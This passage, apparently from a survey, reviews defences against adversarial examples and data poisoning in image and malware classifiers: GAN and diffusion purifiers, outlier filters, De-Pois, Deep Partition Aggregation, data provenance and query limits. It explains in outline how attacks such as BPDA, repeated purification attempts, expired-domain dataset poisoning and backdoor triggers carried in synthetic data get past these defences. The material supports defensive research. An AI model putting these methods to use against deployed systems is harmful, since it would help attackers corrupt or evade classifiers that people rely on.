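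The defence needs a very good generator. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) warns that a badly trained GAN can make the defence much less effective, because an image that the generator cannot reproduce comes out as something else. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) says that the original evidence for the defence covered only FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

An earlier defence of this type, *APE-GAN* (2017), trained a GAN to turn adversarial images back into the originals in a single pass. An attacker can backpropagate through this network as easily as through the classifier. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) notes that Carlini and Wagner successfully attacked both APE-GAN and a similar defence, MagNet. Defense-GAN is harder to attack this way because it runs a search for each image, and the search has no easily computed gradient.

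In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around that problem with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the image but, when calculating the gradient, replaces it with a simple function, such as one that returns its input unchanged. This is reasonable if the cleaned image is close to the original. The attack succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST, so it weakened the defence without breaking it.

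They also found that the generator can itself produce images that fool the classifier. This is a deeper problem, because even a perfect search would return such an image unchanged. *The Robust Manifold Defense* used this idea to build a stronger attack, which looks for two noise inputs that produce nearly identical images but lead the classifier to different answers. The attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. Song and colleagues' latent search relies on the same weakness, since all their images came from a GAN trained on ordinary data.

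### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models have also replaced GANs for removing adversarial patterns from images. The standard method, DiffPure, adds random noise to an image to drown out the pattern, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The pattern survives if too little noise is added, but too much may cause the restored image to show a different object.

Because the noise is random, each run gives a slightly different result, so attackers average the gradient over many runs. The defence's apparent robustness depends heavily on how well they do this. The table shows CIFAR-10 results from *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), which proposes a new purifier. TARO adjusts the image step by step towards versions cleaned at several noise levels, and the variant shown also uses a model of what adversarial changes look like. The DiffPure figure in the last row comes from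 a version with a different diffusion model.

| Attack | Accuracy with DiffPure | Accuracy with TARO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BPDA, averaged over runs | 81.40% | 92.49% |
| PGD, averaged over runs | 51.25% | 86.91% |
| DiffBreak, low-frequency version | 0.0% | 90.10% |

Testing DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, against the BPDA attack makes it look much safer than it is. BPDA usually estimates gradients by assuming that the defence leaves the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works against blurring or JPEG compression, which change an image very little, but gives the wrong gradient for a diffusion model, which alters even clean images. The attack fails because of this error rather than because DiffPure has removed the adversarial pattern.

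The last row is harder to compare with the others because its attack makes smooth, broad changes chosen to look natural, without a fixed limit for each pixel. DiffPure's score of 0% there does not mean that it is useless against changes of 8 levels, where adversarial training scores 72% to 75%.

Other work also suggests that much of the protection comes from the randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random numbers as well as the model and concluded that these defences cannot remove adversarial changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth the perturbation.

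A defence that relies on chance is weaker if the attacker can try again. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, and Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, both criticise tests that purify each adversarial image only once. If an image has a chance $p$ of getting through on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets through at least once in $k$ attempts is

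$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 10\%$, ten attempts succeed 65% of the time. A face-recognition gate that allows ten tries would be in that position.

TARO's results appear better than any from adversarial training, but they are less well established. Wesego and Rooshenas tested it against the DiffBreak attack on only 64 images, averaged over three trials, because each test requires a lot of computation. Without its model of adversarial changes, TARO kept 88.27% accuracy under PGD with an approximate gradient, but only 71.09% under a version of AutoAttack that followed the gradient through the entire process, tested on 128 images. The full version kept 87.50% in the same AutoAttack test. According to Huang and colleagues, RobustBench excludes defences that depend on randomness or on optimisation at the time of use, because better attacks have often broken them. TARO has both features, and its high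 scores come from its own designers.

### Screening the training data

The simplest defence against poisoning is an outlier filter, which removes training examples that lie too far from the rest of their class or have an unusually high loss. To define what normal data looks like, the owner can use a trusted clean set, or assume that poison is a small minority and use the whole dataset. That assumption did not hold in the most severe pGAN test, where most of the images labelled 5 were poison. A filter fitted to those images could easily have treated the genuine 5s as the outliers.

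Filters that remove unusual-looking data work well against crude poison, such as the output of the 2017 autoencoder, but they did little against pGAN. Such filters are generally weak against GANs because the discriminator trains the generator to produce data that looks normal.

*De-Pois* (2021) uses GANs to defend against poisoning. It enlarges a small set of trusted examples with a GAN, then builds a reference model meant to behave as the victim model would if all its training data were clean. It rejects examples on which the two models' predictions differ too much. The paper reports average accuracy above 90% in detecting four kinds of poisoning, without advance knowledge of which kind was used.

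The trusted set is the weak point of this defence. A GAN trained on a few hundred images can generate more like them, but not the unusual handwriting or rare breeds that the set lacks, so the defence may mistake legitimate examples of those for poison. If the attacker gets anything into the trusted set, the GAN will reproduce that too.

Some defences come with a proof instead. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into many separate parts, using a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself. They train one classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote. An added poisoning point lands in a single part, so it can change at most one vote. Changing a vote can take one from the leading class and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the leading class is $v$ votes ahead, the answer cannot change as long as the number of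 added points $r$ satisfies

$$r < \frac{v}{2}.$$

If the winning class leads by 100 votes, 49 poisoning points cannot change the prediction, whether or not a GAN generated them. The proof requires no trusted data and holds however realistic the poison is. It assumes only that the attacker adds no more than the stated number of points.

That number is small on harder tasks. For at least half the test images, the method guaranteed the answer against more than 500 added images on MNIST but only nine on CIFAR-10. Souri and colleagues' guided diffusion attack used 25 to 50 images. Each classifier also learns from only a small part of the data, which lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

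### Limiting the attacker's access

Keeping poisoned data out of a training set is easier than finding it afterwards. A model's owner can record where each file came from, accept data only from known suppliers, and store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. Checking the hash reveals whether a file has changed since the hash was stored, but not whether it was already poisoned.

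Hashes would still stop some realistic attacks. Several large image datasets are lists of web links, and each user downloads the pictures separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues calculated that anyone could have spent $60 on expired web domains and gained control of 0.01% of the images in one such dataset. That is slightly more than the 0.004% to 0.008% that Souri and colleagues needed on ImageNet, although the link-based datasets are used to train other kinds of model.

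Tracking the provenance of training data helps less when a system is meant to learn from data supplied by outsiders. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* describes an attack on a spam filter in which the attacker sends ordinary-looking messages from a blacklisted address. The filter correctly labels them as spam, trains on them and becomes more likely to block legitimate mail, even though every record of the messages' origin would be accurate.

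For evasion, the equivalent control is a limit on queries. This should hinder generators more than other attacks, because training a generator takes so many queries. A limit of a few thousand per customer would make training MalGAN impractical, but DroidBreaker, which sends at most 40 queries per app, would still have enough for dozens of apps. In federated learning, the server can check who joins and use robust aggregation to limit what each participant contributes.

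### Defences against both attacks

Adversarial training gives partial protection against both evasion and poisoning. It teaches a model to ignore small changes, so it undid most of the damage from the training images that Fowl and colleagues altered. It does not protect against pGAN's images, which are not small alterations of existing images, or against a visible trigger.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that networks became more vulnerable to backdoors as they became more robust to adversarial examples. A robust network ignores faint patterns and relies on strong, consistent ones, so it may more readily learn a backdoor trigger such as a bright square that always appears with the same label.

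The current method of robust training also creates a new opportunity for poisoning, because it uses tens of millions of synthetic images. Huang and colleagues, like many researchers, took theirs for CIFAR-10 from an earlier group's release. *Data-Chain Backdoor* shows that a diffusion model can pass a trigger on to classifiers trained on its output. Nobody has suggested that the released images contain a trigger, but a developer who downloads 50 million images to defend against evasion also has to check them for poison.

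Defences against poisoning do not seem to make models more vulnerable to evasion, but they offer little protection against it. A classifier trained on clean data is still easy to fool with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

### Use outside the laboratory

The AdvGAN, MalGAN, IDSGAN and pGAN papers tested their attacks on research models, not on systems in everyday use. Evidence about real attackers has to come from other sources, such as MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that separates real incidents from exercises by security researchers. Two of its incidents are similar to the attacks described here.

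In 2020, someone used the program metame to rewrite one piece of ransomware into many variants, then uploaded them to a website where security companies share malicious files. Some of the variants would not run, but the site still classified them as members of the same ransomware family. ATLAS records this as poisoning because detectors may be trained on such files. The aim was much like that of a poisoning generator, but metame rewrites code by fixed rules and does not learn. The incident is also not evidence that any detector got worse.

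The other case involved a Chinese tax system protected by face recognition. Two people bought photographs of faces, used software to make the faces blink and move, and fed the resulting videos to the system in place of a phone's camera image. They had collected $77 million through fake invoices since 2018.

The animation software may well have used a GAN, but the tax fraud was impersonation, not evasion in the sense used here. An adversarial example is an input on which the model and a person disagree. These videos were meant to look like the real taxpayer to anyone, and a clerk might have accepted them too. Deepfakes that trick employees into sending money are also impersonation, and may involve no victim model at all. Making a classifier more robust to small changes would not stop either kind of fraud, but checking that the video really came from the phone's camera would have stopped the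 tax fraud.

Investigators might not recognise a GAN attack, because an adversarial image or poisoned file does not show whether a generator or a step-by-step search produced it. A successful poisoning attack may also look like an ordinary drop in accuracy. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has tried. A better reason to expect few GAN attacks is that attackers usually have simpler methods available, such as Metame, which needed no training, surrogate model or queries.
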